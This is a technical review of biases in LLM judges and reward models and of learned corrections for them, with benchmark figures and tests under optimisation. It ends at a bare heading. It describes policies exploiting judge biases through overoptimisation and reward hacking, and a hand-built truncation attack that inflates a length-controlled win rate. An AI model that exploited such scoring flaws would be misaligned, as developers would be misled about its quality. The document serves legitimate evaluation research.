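# Do learned corrections for judge and reward-model biases survive optimisation?

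## Judges, reward models and their known biases

Developers of language models need to grade answers that have no single correct form, such as summaries, advice and explanations. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers use other models for most of it. A *judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. A *reward model* is trained on records of preferences to give each answer a single number. Both stand in for the *true reward*, the quality that people want, and both make systematic errors, or biases, in estimating it. For example, they often score long answers higher than their content deserves. Researchers measure such a bias on a fixed collection of answers, the *audit data*, and fit a *learned correction* that offsets it in the score. Developers then train or select models using the corrected score, which changes the answers being scored.

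Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ran a simple version of this sequence. Their *policy* (the language model being trained) was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its score came from a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty for every hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). Raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the policy has to produce the answer itself, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy where it had started, so the penalty caused the drop. They set the penalty by hand, so it is cruder than a correction fitted to data, but it has the same form.

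This raises two questions. Does a correction that removes a bias on the audit data still remove it on the *policy's own outputs*, the answers the policy gives after optimisation? And does the correction make those answers better?

### How a judge or reward model produces a score

To build a reward model, developers collect prompts with two answers each and a record of which answer an annotator chose. They then assume that every answer has a hidden score and that the choice depends on the difference between the two. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives the probability that the annotator chooses $y_1$:

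$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the annotator is predicted to pick each one 50% of the time. If one answer scores one point higher, the predicted probability of picking it is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

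That procedure does not take into account why the annotator chose an answer. If annotators chose the longer answer more often, length predicts their choice and raises the score, whether they chose it because it was more complete or because they were skimming and it looked thorough. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions explain the same preference data, and that collecting more of it does not settle which one is right.

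A judge does not need this fitting. The developer writes a prompt that contains the question, the answer or answers, and usually a rubric (rate accuracy and clarity from 1 to 10, say), and the judge writes a verdict. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, distinguish judges that compare a pair of answers from judges that score one answer alone. They note that context influences the score of a single answer more easily when the judge has no reference answer to compare it with. Some developers also fine-tune a model for judging, though the measurements below show that this does not always improve the results.

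### How a policy comes to optimise a score

The simplest route is selection, as in *best-of-n*, where the policy draws $n$ answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one that the judge or reward model scores highest. The policy's weights don't change. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used 64 candidates in its selection tests. Among answers of equal merit, the system keeps the one with the most surface features that the judge or reward model rewards. Developers do much the same thing on a larger scale when they train several versions of a model and release the one a judge rates best.

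The other route is reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the scorer grades the answers, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. To keep the policy from wandering too far, developers subtract a penalty for its distance from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\tilde{r}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

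In this objective $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\tilde{r}$ is the *proxy reward*, the score that training optimises in place of the true reward, corrected or not. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of parting. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

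$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\tilde{r}(x,y)/\beta}$$

So the best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an answer that scores one point above another gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, in relative probability, whether the point came from a correct fact or an extra paragraph.

Optimisation can exploit a judge's biases without the model intending to deceive anyone. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scored well, so a policy with no representation of the judge would still drift towards long answers if they scored higher. With enough optimisation, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

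The optimisation pressure on a judge's bias depends on how the score is used. If a research group uses a biased judge only to report results, the reported number is wrong but the answers stay the same. A developer who uses the scores to pick the best of ten versions applies some pressure, because the choice favours versions that happen to suit the bias. A training run applies far more, because it grades new answers at every step (600 steps in the length experiment above) and each batch comes from a policy that earlier grades have already changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on prompt-optimisation loops in commercial use, describes the difference between reporting and optimising as one between a wrong number and a wrong direction.

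### The main biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" only for a systematic change in the verdict when something irrelevant to the task changes but the quality of the answers stays the same. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error of knowledge, which is not a bias in this sense.

They illustrate their biases with a question about which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. One answer correctly picks 0.9 and the other picks 0.11.

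- **Length.** The wrong answer opens with a phrase about a detailed examination of the decimal values, and the judge prefers it for being longer.
- **Position.** The verdict changes when the two answers swap places in the prompt.
- **Style and format.** The wrong answer comes with a heading and bold type, and wins on looks.
- **Sycophancy.** The user has said that 0.11 is larger, and the answer that agrees beats the answer that corrects.
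- **Confidence.** "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater" beats a plain or hedged statement of the truth.
- **Self-preference.** The judge wrote the wrong answer itself and scores it higher than other judges would. This one comes from Ye and colleagues, who use a similar pair of decimals.

Both groups list twelve biases, but the lists differ. They include fake citations, emotional tone, claims that a majority favours one answer, and cues about the author's gender or race.

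### Recent measurements

Most measurements of judge bias introduce an irrelevant feature and check whether the verdict changes. Ye and colleagues automated this in a framework called CALM, where a language model rewrites an answer or the judging instructions to add the feature, and the judge decides again. Their *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same. They also ran each judge twice on unchanged material to get a baseline for interpreting the results. ChatGPT repeated 91% of its verdicts on unchanged material, but only 57% when the order of the answers was swapped. For Claude-3.5, the rate fell from 92% to 83%. These judges date from 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

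Zhou and colleagues built a larger test, JudgeBiasBench, and applied it to both judges and reward models. For the stylistic biases, they took pairs of answers from a human preference dataset and had a model remove the stylistic feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one. They used a second model to discard pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. They then counted how many initially correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

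| Judge or reward model | Length | Format | Confidence | Sycophancy | Position | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet (judge) | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini (judge) | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (judge) | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 (fine-tuned judge) | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 45.4 | 30.8 | 42.4 |
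| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 | – | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 19.8 | – | 23.3 |

The two reward models at the bottom are almost equally accurate on the untouched pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but the second loses twice as many correct verdicts when the biases are added, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to bias. The figures at the low end need some discounting. For the Skywork model, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right, a difference that just misses conventional statistical significance. A good part of its 11.4% may therefore reflect instability under rewriting. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old and weak judge, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a clear shift towards wrong verdicts. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the table provides little evidence about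 the newest ones.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that length bias can go in either direction. For school maths problems, they compared an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model, built on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution far more often when it was padded. Several newer models scored the correct solution lower when it was padded, sometimes below the incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and apparently overcorrected.

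The bias toward confident answers was more consistent across the five models. When the correct answer began with an admission of some uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Reward models normally see one answer at a time, but when the options were listed inside the text, results shifted by between 2 and 28% depending on the position of the correct one. The models also showed a weak bias similar to self-preference. Their scores correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings.

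Fein and colleagues tested reward models for sycophancy using only questions that the model got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt in which the user was mistaken. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the bias depends heavily on the prompt.

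The evidence for self-preference is weaker. Ye and colleagues compared the score a judge gave its own answers with the score other judges gave the same answers. Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64 out of 10, while the other judges gave them 6.58. GPT-4o's two scores were nearly equal (7.01 and 6.89), and ChatGPT scored its own answers lower than the other judges did. But a judge that gives all answers high scores would also appear to prefer its own on this measure.

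All of these tests start from a list of known biases. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, tried to find unlisted ones. In their system, a stronger "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers using known biases, the judge explains the verdicts it got wrong, and the teacher checks those explanations for further biases. The system then tests each candidate bias on fresh pairs. Over up to four rounds, it found between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for a model with 1.5 billion parameters), including preferences for novelty and for wording that exactly matches a source. These counts are probably too high, because a candidate passed if it raised the error rate by any amount.

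Their check on length is more solid. Padding the wrong answers from 183 tokens to 375 raised the error rate of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct from 24.9% to 58.5%, and cutting them back to about the old length returned it to 24.6%. They also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time and the best of five strong models did so 20.4% of the time. Another model had already misjudged every item in both orders, so the benchmark is a stress test and its error rates don't represent everyday judging.

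### True reward, bias and noise

Corrections generally rest on a simple picture of what a score contains:

$$s(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

If the score $s$ is the true reward $r^{*}$, plus a bias $b$ that depends on features such as length or tone, plus noise $\varepsilon$ that averages to zero, then we can correct the score by estimating $b$ and subtracting it. Later sections test this decomposition, first on audit data and then under optimisation.

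The trouble is that nobody observes $r^{*}$ and $b$ separately. What one can always do is split the score by least squares, as Lamparth and colleagues do, into a sum of feature terms and a remainder:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_i g_i\,\phi_i(x,y) + s_{\perp}(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a measured feature, each $g_i$ is its coefficient on the audit data, and $s_{\perp}$ is the part of the score uncorrelated with all of the features in that data. This decomposition exists for any score and any features. The length term is not necessarily a bias, because its coefficient also reflects any real quality that correlates with length.

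*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, could not determine whether its judges were reacting to length or whether longer responses really contained more flattery, since praise takes words. Across 1,200 responses, the judges' sycophancy scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.18), and the correlation reached 0.55 among responses to users who invoked authority. In a category where users sought validation for their egos, the correlation was negative because the most sycophantic replies were short and gushing. A judge that simply responded to length would not produce that result. Subtracting a length term would fix the score if the judges were reacting to length, but would remove real signal if longer responses were more sycophantic.

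The length coefficient can also vary between datasets. Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B among the newer models that overcorrect for length on maths solutions, yet its scores rise with length (rank correlation 0.27) on the mixed prompts of RewardBench2, a standard test set for reward models. Some of that rise may reflect better answers, but a length term fitted on one of these datasets would still be wrong for the other.

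## How a learned correction removes a known bias

A developer building a learned correction chooses a feature already known to bias the score, such as length, uses the audit data to estimate how much that feature changes the score, and then removes its influence. The developer can do this in the finished score, inside the reward model, during the reward model's training, or in a second round of judging.

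### Subtracting a fitted term from the score

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares chat models on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads the tested model's answer beside one from a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily answer length changes a model's win rate. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against its own answers by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

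Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

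Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their two answers. The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strength, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ terms are how much that difficulty matters to each model. The tanh function limits the effect of large length differences. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 76% of the largest possible length effect, and an answer three standard deviations longer gets over 99%. $\gamma_x$ is estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard, and the other coefficients are estimated separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change old scores.

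They then set the length term to zero and average what is left over the instructions:

$$\text{win rate}^{\,\mathrm{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose that on some instruction the length term adds 0.8 and the other terms sum to −0.4. The regression predicts a 60% chance of winning with the length term and 40% without it.

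After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions. Other models remained more sensitive to the instructions. Claude 2.1's score ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before the correction and from 18.2% to 30.3% after it, though some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful. Better evidence that the correction improves the score comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. With the correction, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07).

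Dubois and colleagues also found a way to inflate the corrected score. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The fitted regression then attributes the losses to short length, so it predicts a high win rate at equal length. The doctored answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% and a corrected one of 25.9%. Adding a small penalty on the size of $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. They devised this attack by hand, but it shows that a correction can create a new way to raise the score.

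The regression has to know which model wrote each answer and which instruction it answers. A general-purpose reward model has no such records to draw on. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, developed a correction that needs only the answers' scores and lengths. In their version of the split into true reward and bias, the bias depends only on a measured characteristic $c$, here the number of characters. They fit a smooth curve of score against length using LOWESS, a standard method that runs a small regression around each point and gives nearby points more weight. The height of the curve, $\hat r(c)$, is the typical score for an answer of that length. The corrected difference between two answers is

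$$\hat\Delta(y_1, y_2) = \big[r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(c(y_1)) - \hat r(c(y_2))\big]$$

If answers of 1,000 characters typically score 1.0 and answers of 2,000 characters typically score 1.8, a 2,000-character answer that scores 2.0 beats a 1,000-character answer that scores 1.5 by 0.5 points. The correction subtracts the typical 0.8-point gap between those lengths, which leaves a difference of −0.3, so the shorter answer wins.

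Huang and colleagues assume that the expected difference in true reward between two answers is zero whatever their lengths, that the data contain enough answers at every length, and that the bias changes slowly as length changes. A plot of the data gives some idea of whether the last two assumptions hold. The first is hard to check, and it matters most because it treats any average change in reward with length as bias. If longer answers really are better on average, the method subtracts that real difference too. Methods can avoid this assumption if they have human or expert labels to calibrate scores against.

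RewardBench is a test set of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The variant of the correction that subtracts a fixed length penalty before fitting the curve raised accuracy on this set by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. A few models lost accuracy, the worst by about a point. The average size of the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.293 to 0.023, while the fixed penalty alone reduced it only to 0.209. The drop in correlation was almost guaranteed, because each curve was fitted to the same answers used to measure the correlation. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, because the fit never uses information about which answer is better. A similar correction for headings, lists and bold type raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

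### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Length is easy to count, but a hedging tone is not. Fein and colleagues look for the feature in the reward model's activations instead. A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, and a final layer converts that into the score. They average the hidden states of answers that have the feature, which gives $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$, and of answers that lack it, which gives $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the direction they want:

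$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert}$$

For length, the two sets are padded and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems. For uncertainty, they are the same answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". The correction then removes the part of the hidden state that lies along this direction, or along several directions $\mathbf{p}_k$ that have first been made perpendicular to one another:

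$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{k} \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}_k^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}_k$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes that part entirely. For a linear final layer with weights $\mathbf{w}$, which is common, projecting out one direction lowers the score by $\alpha(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})$. This correction therefore also subtracts from the score, but it measures the feature from the activations instead of counting characters.

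The maths problems also show how strongly recent reward models now penalise longer answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the projection.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
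| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

All four newer models do worse when the correct solution is padded, by 7.5 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to how developers curated the training data. If they are right, this is a case of *overcorrection*, where a correction removes so much that the bias changes direction or the true reward falls. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between different models rather than versions of one model trained with and without the curation. Whatever the cause, a length penalty designed for an older reward model would worsen these models' errors on padded solutions.

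The projection closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but did little for the Skywork model built on Llama. DeBERTa's 83.7% had come from length alone, so once the projection removed its preference for padding, the model chose the correct solution less than half the time.

On the mixed prompts of RewardBench2, the newer models' scores rise with length, and the projection increased that correlation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 from 0.37 to 0.44. An increase is the right change for a model that penalises padding, but a developer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the correction had made the bias worse.

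The projection worked best on the bias against uncertainty. Before it was applied, opening the correct answer with a hedge lowered the five models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterwards, the effect of the hedge ranged from a 2-point loss to a 4-point gain. The correction also carried over to RewardBench2. In 257 cases where the projection changed which answer a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answer as more uncertain, at an average of 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4 for the other answer.

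The strength $\alpha$ has to be chosen carefully. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the reward model's preference for high confidence and whether it had the answer right. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$ and vanished at 1.5. For the Llama-based Skywork model, full projection cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, so the direction evidently carried useful information as well as bias in that model.

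The projection reduced position bias in DeBERTa but not in the Llama-based Skywork model. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy on multiple-choice maths across positions of the correct option fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork's stayed at about 7.6.

Sycophancy was harder to correct. On one set of questions, the projection cut the rate at which Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B sided with a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model would have been wrong without a suggestion and the user suggested the right answer, its agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that the projection removes represents agreement in general, including agreement with correct suggestions.

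Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant, but their evidence for this is weaker. They trained linear classifiers to detect each feature in the activations, removed the direction that the classifier used, and tried to detect the feature again. The scores for style fell from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. This looks much like the drop they report for the biases that could be corrected.

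The projections reduced general accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length projection, and the largest loss among the newer models was about two points. However, the formal test of "no meaningful loss" allowed a drop of up to five points, which is as large as the spread among the top five models on that leaderboard.

### Training the reward model against the bias

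A developer who is still training the reward model can try to keep the bias out of the score. The usual way is to train a small second model to capture the bias, and to penalise the reward model whenever the second model succeeds.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, do this in three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and let it pick up a length bias. Next, a small network that receives only an answer's length learns to output a number $\hat r$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score $r$. In the last stage the two models take turns, eight training steps each. On its turns, the reward model minimises

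$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. So it has to predict people's choices while making its scores unpredictable from length, and the small network keeps looking for whatever dependence on length remains.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or dipped. A constant penalty per token, like the one Lamparth and colleagues used, would therefore subtract more from long answers' scores than their length had added.

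Zhao and colleagues tested two reward models on held-out human preferences and split the pairs by whether people chose the longer or shorter answer. With ordinary training, the model built on Gemma2-9B was 80.9% accurate when people chose the longer answer and 47.6% accurate when they chose the shorter one. With bias fitting, those figures were 69.1% and 66.4%. Overall accuracy rose only from 66.4% to 67.3%, because people chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, and favouring length had helped the ordinary model on those. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often want more detail, so a correlation of exactly zero between reward and length may be the wrong target.

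Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, so it also picks up relationships that a correlation misses. With $b$ as the bias label, for instance whether the first answer is the longer one, their objective is

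$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

Nobody can compute either term exactly, so they use bounds. A lower bound on the first term turns out to be the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective. For the second they train a small classifier $q$ to guess $b$ from the reward model's hidden states $H$ for the pair, and estimate an upper bound over a batch of $B$ pairs:

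$$\hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid H_i)\Big]$$

The first part measures how confidently the classifier predicts the pair's own label, and the second measures how confidently it predicts labels taken from the whole batch. If the hidden states contain no information about length, the two are equal on average and the penalty is zero. The classifier and the reward model update in turn on every batch.

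On fixed data, the correction reduced length bias modestly. The correlation between score and length on the RM-Bench test set was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with the correction. The ordinarily trained model tended to score longer answers higher even though the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt).

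The method did better on biases that Li and colleagues deliberately added to the training data. To simulate sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right" to the start of answers in 80% of the training pairs, more often to the preferred answer, and tested the reward model with the phrase attached to the worse answers. Accuracy was 79.7% with ordinary training and 86.2% with the corrected training. In another experiment, they mislabelled a small share of training pairs so that bold text counted as better. The ordinary reward model chose the bold version of an answer 89% of the time, and the corrected one 51%. The sycophancy result doesn't contradict that of Fein and colleagues, because a fixed opening phrase is a much simpler target than the agreement they failed to isolate.

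### Asking the judge to reconsider

Many judges are commercial models whose weights and activations outsiders can't access. Instructions alone do little to correct a judge's bias. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) told LLaMA-3.1-70B to avoid a preference for length, and its accuracy on a length test rose only from 56.2% to 57.6%. They built a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to review the judge's verdicts.

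The bias detector's training data starts with answer pairs in two versions, one ordinary and one designed to trigger a bias. In the length test, the correct answer to a maths problem is a worked solution in the ordinary version and a bare final number in the biased one, while the wrong answer stays at about 139 tokens. If a judge gets the ordinary version right and the biased version wrong, its verdict is labelled as biased. A larger reasoning model then explains each case, and an explanation is kept only if it reaches the correct label. The detector was fine-tuned on about 1,670 of these explanations, covering length, position, emotional tone and false claims about what most people prefer.

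In use, the detector reads the question, the answers, the judge's verdict and the judge's name. If it finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge receives the detector's explanation and decides again, and the process repeats until the detector finds no bias or a limit on rounds is reached. The explanation improves accuracy more than a warning alone. For GPT-4o on the length test, a warning alone raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.4%, and the full explanation raised it to 91.2%.

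Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter version of the detector raised accuracy on the biased pairs by 37.2 points for length, 9.9 for majority claims and 8.5 for tone. For position, the share of pairs that a judge got right in both orders rose by 7.2 points.

The length figure overstates the method's benefit, at least for weak judges. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on the biased pairs rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but it was right on both versions of a problem only 44.0% of the time. It was therefore right on at most 52% of the ordinary versions, which is about chance. The correct answer is always the short one in the biased pairs, so the detector's explanations may mainly have steered this judge towards short answers. GPT-4o was right on both versions 86.6% of the time, which is harder to explain that way. The detector also helped on factual questions, raising Claude-3.5-haiku's accuracy from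 71.2% to 79.6%, although its length examples had all been maths problems.

A developer who can change the judge's weights can also use training to correct the bias. Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on pairs like those in JudgeBiasBench, where the worse answer has an irrelevant feature. A judge that relies on the feature gets these pairs wrong, so training discourages that reliance. But the judge may learn the opposite bias. If the worse answer always has extra formatting, for example, the judge can get every pair right by choosing the plainer answer. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues trained a detector on bias labels without explanations, it came to treat shorter answers as correct. Ordinary fine-tuning for judging does not reliably prevent bias either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Prometheus 2, a model built for evaluation, chose correctly in only 1.4% of pairs when the prompt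 included a claim that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer.

### Tests with a policy

The correction from Dubois and colleagues and the bias detector have so far been tested only on answers that nobody had optimised against them. Dubois and colleagues proposed using their correction in training but left that to others, and the detector's results come from fixed pairs. The detector would also be slow in a training loop, since it adds 6.6 seconds to each verdict when it handles them one at a time. The other methods have been tested under some optimisation, as the table shows. LC stands for the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval, and DPO and PPO are training methods explained below.

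| Correction | Policy and optimisation | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Fein and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, best of 64, maths | 62.1% correct | 62.8% correct |
| Bias fitting (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, best of 8 | LC 68.3%, 148 tokens | LC 72.6%, 125 tokens |
| Bias fitting (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | LC 58.6%, 254 tokens | LC 62.2%, 174 tokens |
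| Local regression (Huang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | – | LC about 9.5 points higher |
| Mutual information (Li and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PPO | 62.8% on nine benchmarks, 754 tokens | 66.2%, 679 tokens |

The maths result for projection averages five reward models, and the whole gain comes from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four averaged 69.4% before and after projection. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the corrected choices slightly beat the uncorrected ones for four reward models, with length-controlled win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. They lost for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, at 46.2%. For these prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new length direction from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from maths problems.

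Fein and colleagues also ran the local regression of Huang and colleagues on the same candidates. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, and within prompts the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the five reward models the within-prompt correlation changed sign, so shorter answers now tended to get higher corrected scores. A curve fitted to all prompts at once combines the reward model's response to length with the tendency for some prompts to get answers that are both longer and better scored. Independent re-tests would be valuable because Fein and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, but the distinction between pooled and within-prompt correlations doesn't depend on who measures them.

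Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. These experiments used the reward model only to decide which answer counted as preferred. Huang and colleagues took five existing answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, fitted their curve to those same 300,000 answers, and paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. Zhao and colleagues relabelled 8,000 existing pairs. Neither team had to use the corrected score to grade the new answers that the policy learned to give.

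The gains from DPO still look real. The LC win rate is itself corrected for length, so it could favour policies trained with a length correction, but the ordinary win rate also rose in Zhao and colleagues' results, from 61.7% to 67.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. On the eight standard benchmarks that Huang and colleagues checked, DPO with the uncorrected score lowered one Gemma policy's average from 63.7 to 55.3. The correction reduced such losses but did not eliminate them.

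Only Li and colleagues had the corrected reward model grade new answers throughout training. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for one pass through 20,000 prompts. The resulting policy gave shorter answers, and a Qwen3 judge preferred it to the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons on a set of hard prompts. About three quarters of the policy's gain on the nine benchmarks came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension test, fell from 66.5% to 62.0%.

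With a fixed length penalty in the same experiment, the average fell to 61.4%. TriviaQA improved and MMLU dropped by seven points, the reverse of what Lamparth and colleagues found with their penalty, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to how much a length correction hurts performance. The corrected reward model did better than the penalty on both policies Li and colleagues trained. They compared the policies on these benchmarks after one pass, so the results don't show whether the advantage would have grown or shrunk with further training.

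## The assumption that the bias stays fixed

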